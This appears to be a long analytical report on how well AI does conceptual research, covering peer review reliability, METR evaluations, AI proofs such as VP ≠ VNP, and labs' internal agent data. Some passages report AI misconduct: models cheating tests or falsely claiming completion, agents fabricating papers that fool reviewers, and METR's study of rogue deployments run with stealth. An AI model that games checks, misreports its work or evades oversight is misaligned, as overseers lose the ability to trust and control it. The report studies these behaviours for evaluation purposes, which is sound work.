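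Experts may be poor at predicting results regardless of who had the idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and models could predict which of two ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. On a small set of pairs from natural language processing, human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. A language model trained on past results and able to look up related papers was right 64.4 percent of the time. Models without that training did no better than chance on the full test.

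These studies used models that are now far out of date, so they are weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas today. Their findings about reviewers should stay relevant for longer. A blind study with 79 expert reviewers found a statistically significant advantage, but much of it disappeared when the ideas were tested in experiments.

Ideas about prompting can be tested by experiment, so Si and colleagues could correct reviewers' first ratings by paying people to carry out the ideas. If reviewers also overrate AI's conceptual ideas, experiments won't reveal the error.

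### Designing evaluations at METR

One of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The task combines empirical and conceptual research, because people can build and run an evaluation, but whether its results would mean anything is a conceptual question. METR's researchers are well placed to judge the designs because designing evaluations is their job and they would use a good design themselves.

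News coverage of the results seems to conflict. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

Both statements can be true if a design can pass the bar without being worth the weeks it would take to build. The first statement might also describe the designs as a whole, and the second only the newest models. Newsroom America does not define the bar, so "borderline above" does not necessarily mean that METR would use the design. A cautious reading that fits both statements is that models improved noticeably within a year and the best are now close to acceptable, but have not yet given METR a design it wants.

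Finding no useful designs is stronger evidence when more designs are scored. If a quarter of a model's designs were useful and METR scored ten, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of finding none (0.75¹⁰). Finding none in 100 would suggest a true rate below about 3 percent. Even a low rate could matter in practice if researchers can quickly read the designs and discard the bad ones.

The verbal grades don't give a rate of progress either. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be large or small, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

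An earlier METR test shows a similar contrast within a single model. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, before its release, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. MLE-bench and PaperBench fix those choices in advance, so neither would have exposed this weakness. However, the evidence for it comes from one task, and METR described the whole evaluation as preliminary.

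### Strategic judgment in the Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside an AI company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that, where progress is easy to verify, agents in the assessment completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Such work includes rewriting existing software, finding security holes and making a program faster. The agents were significantly weaker on problems that required strategic judgment, stealth and the ability to model adversaries.

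We would expect that pattern if AI learns checkable tasks first, but it is only indirect evidence about research. An agent trying to run undetected needs to predict what security staff will notice and decide when to act. Choosing a research question takes a different kind of judgment, and an agent could be good at one and bad at the other. Developers' priorities may also explain part of the result, since companies have strong commercial reasons to make agents good at optimising software and little reason to make them good at hiding from the company's own staff.

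### How reliable peer review is

Conferences and journals already grade research without an answer key. Experts review each submission, and editors or senior reviewers decide whether to accept it. An obvious test of AI's research ability is therefore whether its papers pass peer review.

NeurIPS has measured the reliability of its own reviews twice. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9 percent. Each committee aimed to accept about 22.5 percent of papers. If the disagreements split evenly, about 13 percent of papers got in with the first committee but not with the second. So the second committee would have rejected

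13 / 22.5 ≈ 58 percent

of the papers that the first accepted. If both committees had drawn lots, that figure would have been 77.5 percent. Peer review did better than a lottery, but more than half of the accepted papers owed their place partly to which committee read them.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment with 882 submissions in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 23 percent of these submissions, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the process had been run again. Reviewing was therefore about as reliable as before, or slightly more so.

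In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence reanalysed the 2014 scores and estimated that about half of the variation was subjective, meaning that it reflected individual reviewers' opinions rather than judgments they shared. Rejected papers with higher scores went on to get more citations, but scores and citations were unrelated among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

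Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since fashionable topics attract more of them, but the finding still matters for measuring the gap between AI and the best researchers. A measure that separates bad papers from adequate ones can show that AI has become competent. It is much less useful for showing when AI has caught up with the best researchers, because that requires telling good papers from very good ones.

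Noise alone is manageable, because averaging more reviews reduces it. If a single score has a reliability of 0.5, the averaging formula from LMCA gives a reliability of 0.75 for three reviewers and 0.9 for nine. Noise is even less of a problem when comparing large groups of papers. If a conference reviewed 200 AI papers and 200 human papers and accepted about a quarter of each, chance would typically shift each group's acceptance rate by only about 3 percentage points. An organiser could detect a moderate difference between the groups even though many of the individual decisions were close to arbitrary.

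### AI papers that passed, and errors that reviewers miss

Validity is harder to establish than reliability. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the Japanese company Sakana AI tested whether a paper written by AI could pass peer review. Its system came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. People chose three of the papers and, with the organisers' agreement, submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones.

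One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, but Sakana AI withdrew it before publication as planned. The paper reported that a method for helping networks combine what they had learned did not work, which suited a workshop devoted to disappointing results. Workshops at such conferences often accept 60 to 70 percent of submissions, compared with 20 to 30 percent for the main programme. One success in three is therefore no better than the usual workshop rate, although three papers are too few to conclude much. Sakana AI judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard, and it found mistakes in the references, including one that credited a well-known type of network to the wrong researcher.

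Soon afterwards, in 2025, the company Intology announced that a paper by its system Zochi would appear in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People checked the results before submission. So by 2025 AI could sometimes produce work that reviewers accepted at a selective venue. How far that shows research ability depends on which errors the reviewers would have noticed.

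In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sent the papers to about 600 reviewers for the journal BMJ. The planted errors gave them an answer key, which peer review normally lacks. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, and training raised this only slightly.

AI reviewers could check more papers more cheaply, but they can be fooled too. In *BadScientist* (2025), Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an agent write convincing papers without running any real experiments. AI reviewers often scored these papers high enough for acceptance. Sometimes a reviewer noted signs of fabrication and still gave a passing score.

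Whether extra reviewers would have helped in the BMJ experiment depends on which errors each reviewer missed. Suppose every reviewer had a 29 percent chance of finding each error, independently of the others. Three reviewers together would then find 1 − 0.71³, or about 64 percent, of the errors. But if everyone found the same two or three obvious errors and missed the rest, three reviewers would find no more than one reviewer would.

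### Why more experts may not be enough

In their paper for the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues argue that the second case is common in alignment research. They say human judgment is systematically flawed on some of the field's tasks, such as deciding which research directions deserve more resources.

Bowkis and colleagues take their evidence mainly from the history of science. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although no experiment had detected it. Asking more physicists would have produced the same answer. They changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct the error because they could test the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology,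 where hypotheses are harder to verify, and that alignment research cannot safely rely on it.

Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss averaging ratings, but a simple model shows what their argument implies for it. Suppose each expert's rating of a paper is the sum of the paper's true quality, an error that all the experts share and an error of the expert's own. If the shared error has a standard deviation of *b* and the individual errors have one of *s*, the typical error in the average of *k* ratings is

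√(*b*² + *s*²/*k*).

Adding experts shrinks only the second term. The table uses an invented case in which individual errors are typically 1 point and shared errors half a point:

| Experts | Typical error without a shared error | Typical error with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The first few experts reduce the error a great deal. It then levels off near 0.5, and the last 84 experts in the table reduce it very little. The experts' close agreement would be misleading, because an estimate based on how much they differ would put the error at only 0.1.

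For example, if Si and colleagues had collected 3,000 reviews of the ideation proposals instead of 298, they would have measured the AI's lead more precisely and probably with a smaller *p*-value, but they still would not have learned that the lead would vanish once people did the experiments.

Reviewers may also share more errors when they judge work done by AI. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a set of papers has equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones, or 55 percent overall. If training then eliminates the obvious errors, the same reviewers catch only 20 percent of what remains. An estimate of reviewers' accuracy based on human papers would then be far too high for AI papers.

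Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make some mistakes that no human would, which reviewers may not think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent tests a model for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) but gives the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Later AI systems might produce arguments that people cannot follow. Agents that share training data may make the same errors, so a second AI's agreement would add little evidence that the first is right.

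They point to signs of this behaviour in current models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 percent of samples. Researchers could count these failures because the tasks were checkable and known in advance to have no honest solution. On a judgment task, an unjustified claim of success would be much harder to count.

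### What could be said in reply

The argument shows that shared errors would limit expert ratings, but not how large those errors are. The aether is a striking example of a shared error, but Bowkis and colleagues themselves note that physics made enormous progress despite such mistakes. In the NeurIPS data, about half of the variation in scores came from differences between reviewers. Averaging scores across more reviewers would remove most of that variation, so it makes sense to add reviewers first and address shared errors once the noise is low.

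Measuring the gap between AI and human experts also requires only a comparison of the two. If reviewers overrate every paper on a fashionable theory by a point, AI and human papers on that theory gain equally and the comparison is unaffected. Only errors that favour one side distort it. The AI ideas' scores fell after execution, which suggests that such errors exist, and training on human approval would tend to make them larger.

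A more varied group of reviewers can reduce some of the errors that similar reviewers share. If everyone from one research tradition overrates a certain kind of argument, people from other traditions will disagree with them, and averaging the ratings will reduce the error. For alignment, that might mean including philosophers, statisticians and engineers who doubt the field's usual assumptions. The ratings would be more accurate, but they would look less reliable because the reviewers would agree less. Errors common to all people, such as being impressed by fluent writing, would remain.

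Another approach is to improve each judgment. Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training judges carefully, making the important decisions in a piece of work easier to find, and using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous opinions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. They expect these measures to help but not to be sufficient. Dividing a question into parts could also help if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Someone must then combine the answers, which is difficult when several may rest on the same mistaken assumption.

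Researchers might measure shared errors directly by having experts judge work whose real quality somebody else knows, as with planted errors and delayed experiments. Bowkis and colleagues propose two versions. In one, non-experts judge questions that are hard for them but easy for specialists, and the specialists' answers serve as the answer key. Researchers can then see which forms of help bring the non-experts closer to the specialists. In the other, models work on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ends. An agent might receive the notes, code and meeting records from the first half of a project and try to continue it. Graders could then compare its decisions with those of the human researchers and with what turned out to work.

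The second version would test much of what current benchmarks leave out, including choosing what to try next. It could also measure how well expert ratings of the agent's plans predict success, as Si and colleagues did for ideas about prompting. Its main limitation is that finished projects are a biased sample of research. Because these projects were completed and people came to agree on their results, they mostly involve questions whose answers eventually become clear. The sample would not include shared errors about questions that are still open.

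## Mathematics and theoretical physics as a test of what drives the gap

AI may lag at conceptual research because it is weak at abstract thought, or because it is weak wherever nobody can check the result. Mathematics and theoretical physics can help separate these explanations, since much of the work is very abstract but has answers that a program or an expert can check. AI should do badly there if the obstacle is abstract thought, and well if it is a lack of checkable results. Research problems in these fields are also a much harder test than DTBench's decision theory questions, on which the results already favoured the second explanation.

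### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 research problems in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. They asked experts for problems that related to current research, had answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess, and had no published solution. They kept problems that AI could already solve because they wanted a representative set rather than one chosen to be hard for the models.

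Some experts took unpublished results from their notes, but more often experts changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem asks for the Page time, roughly when a black hole begins to give back information, in a model with four spacetime dimensions, whereas the published paper covers five. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, the few other experts able to solve it would have needed several days.

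A program scored only the final answers. Physicists often give an answer as a formula, which can be written in many equivalent ways. Using a language model to compare formulas would have introduced errors, so Chandra and colleagues added numbers to the questions. One question originally asked how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The final version gives values for the material and the particle, and asks for the rate at two different axion masses.

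Each agent tried every problem once with web search and once without:

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.30 per problem. It answered 49 of 50 problems correctly, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 89 to nearly 100 percent for its true success rate, so its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could be chance. No other model solved the problem it missed, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. The weaker models made some mistakes that an expert would have spotted at once. For example, two of them used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged on the Page time problem.

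### When the answer key was wrong

At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. GPT-6 Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case.

The original key would therefore have capped scores below 100 percent, and a model at that cap would have looked worse than the experts even though it was more accurate. The correction was possible because an expert could redo the calculation and find the mistake. When a model judges an argument better than Emery Cooper does, it loses points on LMCA unless she changes her mind, and she has no calculation to redo. It may therefore be hard to use tests of judgment to show that a model has passed expert level.

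The checking was somewhat lopsided, since disagreements with GPT-6 Astra exposed the errors. If the model and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed. That probably happened rarely, because two faulty calculations seldom give the same long number.

A more serious limitation is that these problems require little originality. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known techniques. Turning off web search made little difference, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the literature. Some experts had also used AI to solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked. The results are strong evidence that AI can carry out abstract calculations, but weak evidence that it can find a new approach when the known ones fail.

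### A conjecture from 1979

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by Claude that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured 47 years earlier. Claude had no known solution to adapt.

The conjecture is about two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If the rows of a two-by-two table are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, both formulas use every possible way of choosing one number from each row without using a column twice, and multiply the numbers in each choice. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A table with 10 rows has 3,628,800 products, but a shortcut gives the determinant of a table with *n* rows in roughly *n*³ steps. The best known method for the permanent needs about 2ⁿ steps.

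Valiant asked whether the permanent has a shortcut too. Lance Fortnow defines the terms in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). An algebraic circuit builds a formula by addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results. VP is essentially the class of formulas whose number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. VNP also includes sums of exponentially many values of such formulas. Valiant proved that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so the two classes differ if and only if the permanent has no small circuits.

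Claude proved that, for some positive constant *c* and large enough *n*, a circuit for the permanent needs at least this many operations:

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3)), with logarithms to base 2.

The exponent on the right keeps growing, so the expression eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, but the growth is slow. If *c* were 1, the exponent would be 2 for a table with 256 rows and would reach 10 only at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. The result was still a large advance. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, notes that in more than forty years nobody had proved a bound for the permanent above the order of *n*² log *n*.

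Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports how Anthropic describes the division of work. Together with the history of the problem, it gives this picture:

| Contribution | Source |
|---|---|
| The definitions, the conjecture and the theorem about the permanent | Valiant |
| The proof, the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of formal proof | Claude |
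| Help with presentation | Anthropic's researchers |
| Checking that every step follows | Lean, a proof checker |
| Checking that the formal theorem is the one Valiant meant | People |

Lean cannot check that the formal definitions match Valiant's, as 凤凰网 points out. If the formal definition of a circuit accidentally ruled out reusing intermediate results, Lean would accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem. People have to compare the definitions themselves, which is far less work than checking 73,000 lines. The comparison is straightforward here because Valiant's definitions have been standard for decades.

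Less than four hours after Anthropic released its proof, OpenAI released one with a slightly weaker bound. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the two proofs use similar techniques. Both begin with a difficult step that compresses the problem, then finish with diagonalization, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley designed to answer a closely related question about the permanent and the determinant. The models therefore did more than fill in the details of the best-known human plan.

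### What the proofs rule out

AI has proved VP ≠ VNP, the Riemann hypothesis and the unique games conjecture. A system that was generally weak at abstract thought probably could not have done this, so abstraction alone has not held AI back.

In the summer, a narrower version of the weakness looked more plausible, namely that models might be good at finding unusual objects but worse at proving that none exist. Gowers (2026) observed in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that almost all the most famous problems solved by AI had been settled by counterexamples. He already doubted that the explanation was so simple, because models had also proved difficult statements. VP ≠ VNP counts strongly against it, because the theorem covers every possible small circuit.

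These successes don't show that AI can solve most open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 of them, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the company's AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it received, so it must have tried more than 3,700. A low success rate matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because a proof checker can pick out the successes. If an AI wrote 3,700 essays on what makes a system aligned and 370 were excellent, somebody would have to read them all and might still choose the wrong ones.

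The results fit the view that AI is strong where people can check its work, but they would also fit if AI does well in any field with a large and careful literature. Perhaps alignment is too young to have one. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) says a key ingredient is that models have absorbed all past work in mathematics, which no person can do. Philosophy helps to separate these explanations because it has an enormous literature and few checkable answers. Models have been worse than human experts at rating philosophical arguments, which gives some support to the checkability explanation. This support is limited because philosophical writing also contains more unresolved disagreement for a model to learn from.

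### The work that comes before a well-posed problem

Everything so far concerns problems that somebody had already stated precisely. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first construct theories, then decide what to ask of them, then turn those questions into calculations. TheoPhysEval starts after all three steps. Similarly, Valiant had chosen the definitions and the question long before Claude found the proof. Goldberg reports that a single prompt can now solve some difficult problems, but her example prompt names the problem and suggests work to build on.

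If choosing questions and definitions is the conceptual part of theoretical research, success at proofs tests little of it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) publishes a declaration that supports this reading, by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. For generations, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified until students could learn it. AI companies can now announce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them.

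The medallists doubt that solving problems is still a valid test of understanding. People could rarely solve a famous problem without learning something important, but a model might, by taking a different route. This is a reason for caution about treating the proofs as evidence of understanding, though the declaration offers no evidence that the models lack insight, and it refers to "AI-conceived ideas" that mathematicians would need to develop. It is mainly about what happens to human understanding.

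Mathematicians also disagree about whether understanding is the main goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to those who want understanding and value problems as a means. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its attitude was wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the idea of mathematical understanding has changed before, for example when mathematicians began to use computer-assisted proofs.

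The argument more relevant to the gap is that people need understanding to find good questions. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that nobody can work out what they need to know if they lack crucial understanding. If that is also true of AI, a system that solved problems without understanding them would still need people to pose the problems.

### Can AI propose good definitions and conjectures?

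The proofs contain some evidence that it can. A long proof usually needs new intermediate definitions and statements, and the compression step in VP ≠ VNP was far from routine. But the proof checker provided a test of whether those ideas led to the theorem. Proposing a definition that people will find useful for questions they have not yet asked is a different skill.

Chandra and colleagues doubt that current agents have this skill. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The agents were also poor at switching from a problem that proved too hard to an easier one that was just as interesting, as good researchers do. The researchers say that they cannot quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences. They offer the impressions as a possible reason why AI has yet to make a notable breakthrough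 in theoretical physics on its own.

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the mathematician dynomight (2026) gives a rough personal estimate that AI has made them about 50 percent more productive, even though it often does hours of work in minutes. The work includes thinking of theorems, proving them and reorganising the results, and AI is still bad at some of it. By the formula for the limit on research output, a 50 percent gain means the steps AI does not speed up took at most two thirds of the original time. Part of that time went on understanding the results.

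Predictions about what AI cannot do have a poor record. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. Within a month, Claude had supplied the key ideas for VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. In the same post, he admitted that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs at all within five years. After the VP ≠ VNP result, he still advised readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. If he is right that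 P versus NP needs new techniques, an AI proof would show that AI can build a new framework for a famous problem that needs one, but not that it can choose which problem to work on.

Measuring that choice is difficult even in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on 22 of 29 tasks in the "Discover" part of *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing and extending theoretical physics. Each task has a fixed number of points, so somebody had already decided what would earn them. A program could check whether a model's own conjectures are true, but true conjectures aren't always worth knowing. For example, a computer can produce endless true statements about the digits of large numbers, and almost none of them matter.

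In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that mathematicians reward "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded proofs. Grading these explanations would require judgment, so it would have the same problems of reliability and shared error as peer review.

Definitions may be easier to test. Researchers could give a new definition to one group of agents but not another, then compare how many theorems each group proves or how long the proofs are. Valiant's definitions would probably have passed an early version of this test, because he could immediately prove that the permanent was as hard as anything in VNP. The test would work less well for alignment, because a definition of an aligned system could lead to many elegant theorems and still misdescribe what people want from AI.

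## Records of AI use inside laboratories

Benchmarks and open conjectures give AI a question that somebody has already stated. AI companies can also record what happens when their researchers give AI daily work, including less defined tasks such as deciding what to try next and explaining an odd result. OpenAI has published the most detail, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Google has published some findings, and METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data.

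### How often agents finish delegated tasks

By October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures from the November report:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
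| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI explained how it had produced an earlier version of these rates. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions by whether the task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

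The estimated task lengths are probably rough. Each row of the table spans only a factor of two, so errors as large as those in METR's own estimates would put many tasks in the wrong row and make success rates for short and long tasks look more alike than they are.

Judging success is also difficult because an error may be found only after the session ends. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A classifier given only the original sessions would have had to detect that error itself.

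In the six months before the September report, researchers also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could mean supplying a missing password or telling the agent that its hypothesis made no sense. Only the second kind would show that the agent lacked research judgment, but the count does not distinguish between them.

### Where agents help and where they struggle

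Agents' success varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in the November data agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. People can usually test whether inference code works, so how easily work can be checked does not alone explain the difference. The coding tasks may simply have been longer. Whatever the reason, a company's agents could do very well at one part of empirical research and still be unreliable at another large part.

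OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. It measured the output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the tokens.

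Token counts are a poor measure of how much planning matters, because an agent may write thousands of lines while watching an experiment, whereas advice to abandon it takes one sentence. OpenAI states directly that people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale systems up, which is a better reason to think that people still make most of the decisions.

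The researchers' accounts suggest that agents are weak at this work but improving. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

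If the interviewees are right about GPT-6.2 Astra, agents have begun to help develop the ideas behind a leading model as well as implement them. Researchers can test these ideas by training a model and measuring the result, so the work is empirical research in Carlsmith's sense. Such contributions are evidence of better research taste where experiments give feedback, but they give little evidence of whether agents can find good ideas where no experiment can help.

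Much of the other data describes activity. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. In October the figure was $2,400, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because few people still came, which is better evidence that agents had replaced some human help.

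Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time involved and relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. The Rundown AI points out that this measure differs from OpenAI's success rate, which measures how often delegation works. A company that delegated only a few easy tasks could score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's.

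Google was more cautious in October. Its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. This is compatible with OpenAI's findings, because agents could finish many more tasks without speeding up research overall if researchers spent the time saved waiting for computing power or checking the agents' work.

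### Benchmark horizons and company data

The longest time horizon that METR measured for a public model in November was 27 hours, yet OpenAI's agents failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam tried to measure this discrepancy. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the METR horizons they imply, then compared these with the length of real tasks on which agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80 percent of the time.

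| Source of the expected horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of matched models | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark scores of the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress | 111 | 114 |

The benchmark-based horizon for the best models was 26.7 hours. Dividing this by Naam's ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

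Those figures are low, even though agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's logistic formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough horizons if 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, are used as typical task lengths. In October, the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones. The two lengths are one doubling apart, so the log-odds fell by 0.46 per doubling. The 50 percent horizon is therefore about a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours. The 80 percent horizon is another ln(0.8/0.2)/0.46, or about three, doublings below that, which makes it about one-eighth as long.

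| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 percent figures are very uncertain because this calculation uses only two points per month and extends the curve far below two hours. Still, the October figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and the calculation agrees with his observation that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks predict. But the 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's 3.6 months. How fast AI seems to be improving at work therefore depends heavily on the success rate used.

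Naam's main explanation is that benchmark designers choose tasks with clear success or failure so that they can score models mechanically, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. He credits METR with understanding this problem and trying to fix it. In an addendum, he discusses three objections: that the Epoch index may not be the right measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some real tasks may be impossible.

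The objection to the index has some merit. Naam's inferred horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success nearly equals the longest horizon METR measured for a public model at 50 percent success. A model's horizon at 80 percent is usually much shorter than its horizon at 50 percent, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. Unless unreleased models were far ahead of public ones in September, the conversion from index scores to horizons probably exaggerates what the benchmarks imply.

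Anthropic's lead could explain part of the largest ratios, which compare the best models anywhere with the agents at OpenAI and Google. It cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those use models matched to each company's data. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because, he says, the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls on Anthropic to release such figures.

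Impossible tasks could matter even more. A researcher might ask an agent to make a method work when it cannot work, a task no one could complete. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, an agent has to finish 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall (0.80/0.85). If more than 20 percent are impossible, no agent can have an 80 percent horizon. Benchmarks largely avoid this problem because their designers can remove impossible tasks.

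The 50 percent horizon is less sensitive to impossible tasks, since an agent would need to finish only 59 percent of the other tasks to reach 50 percent overall. On that measure, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data. Part of the remaining difference may arise because METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time an employee who knows the code would need. If a newcomer takes four times as long, the 2.2-hour tasks would count as nearly nine hours on METR's scale, and the ratio would fall to about three.

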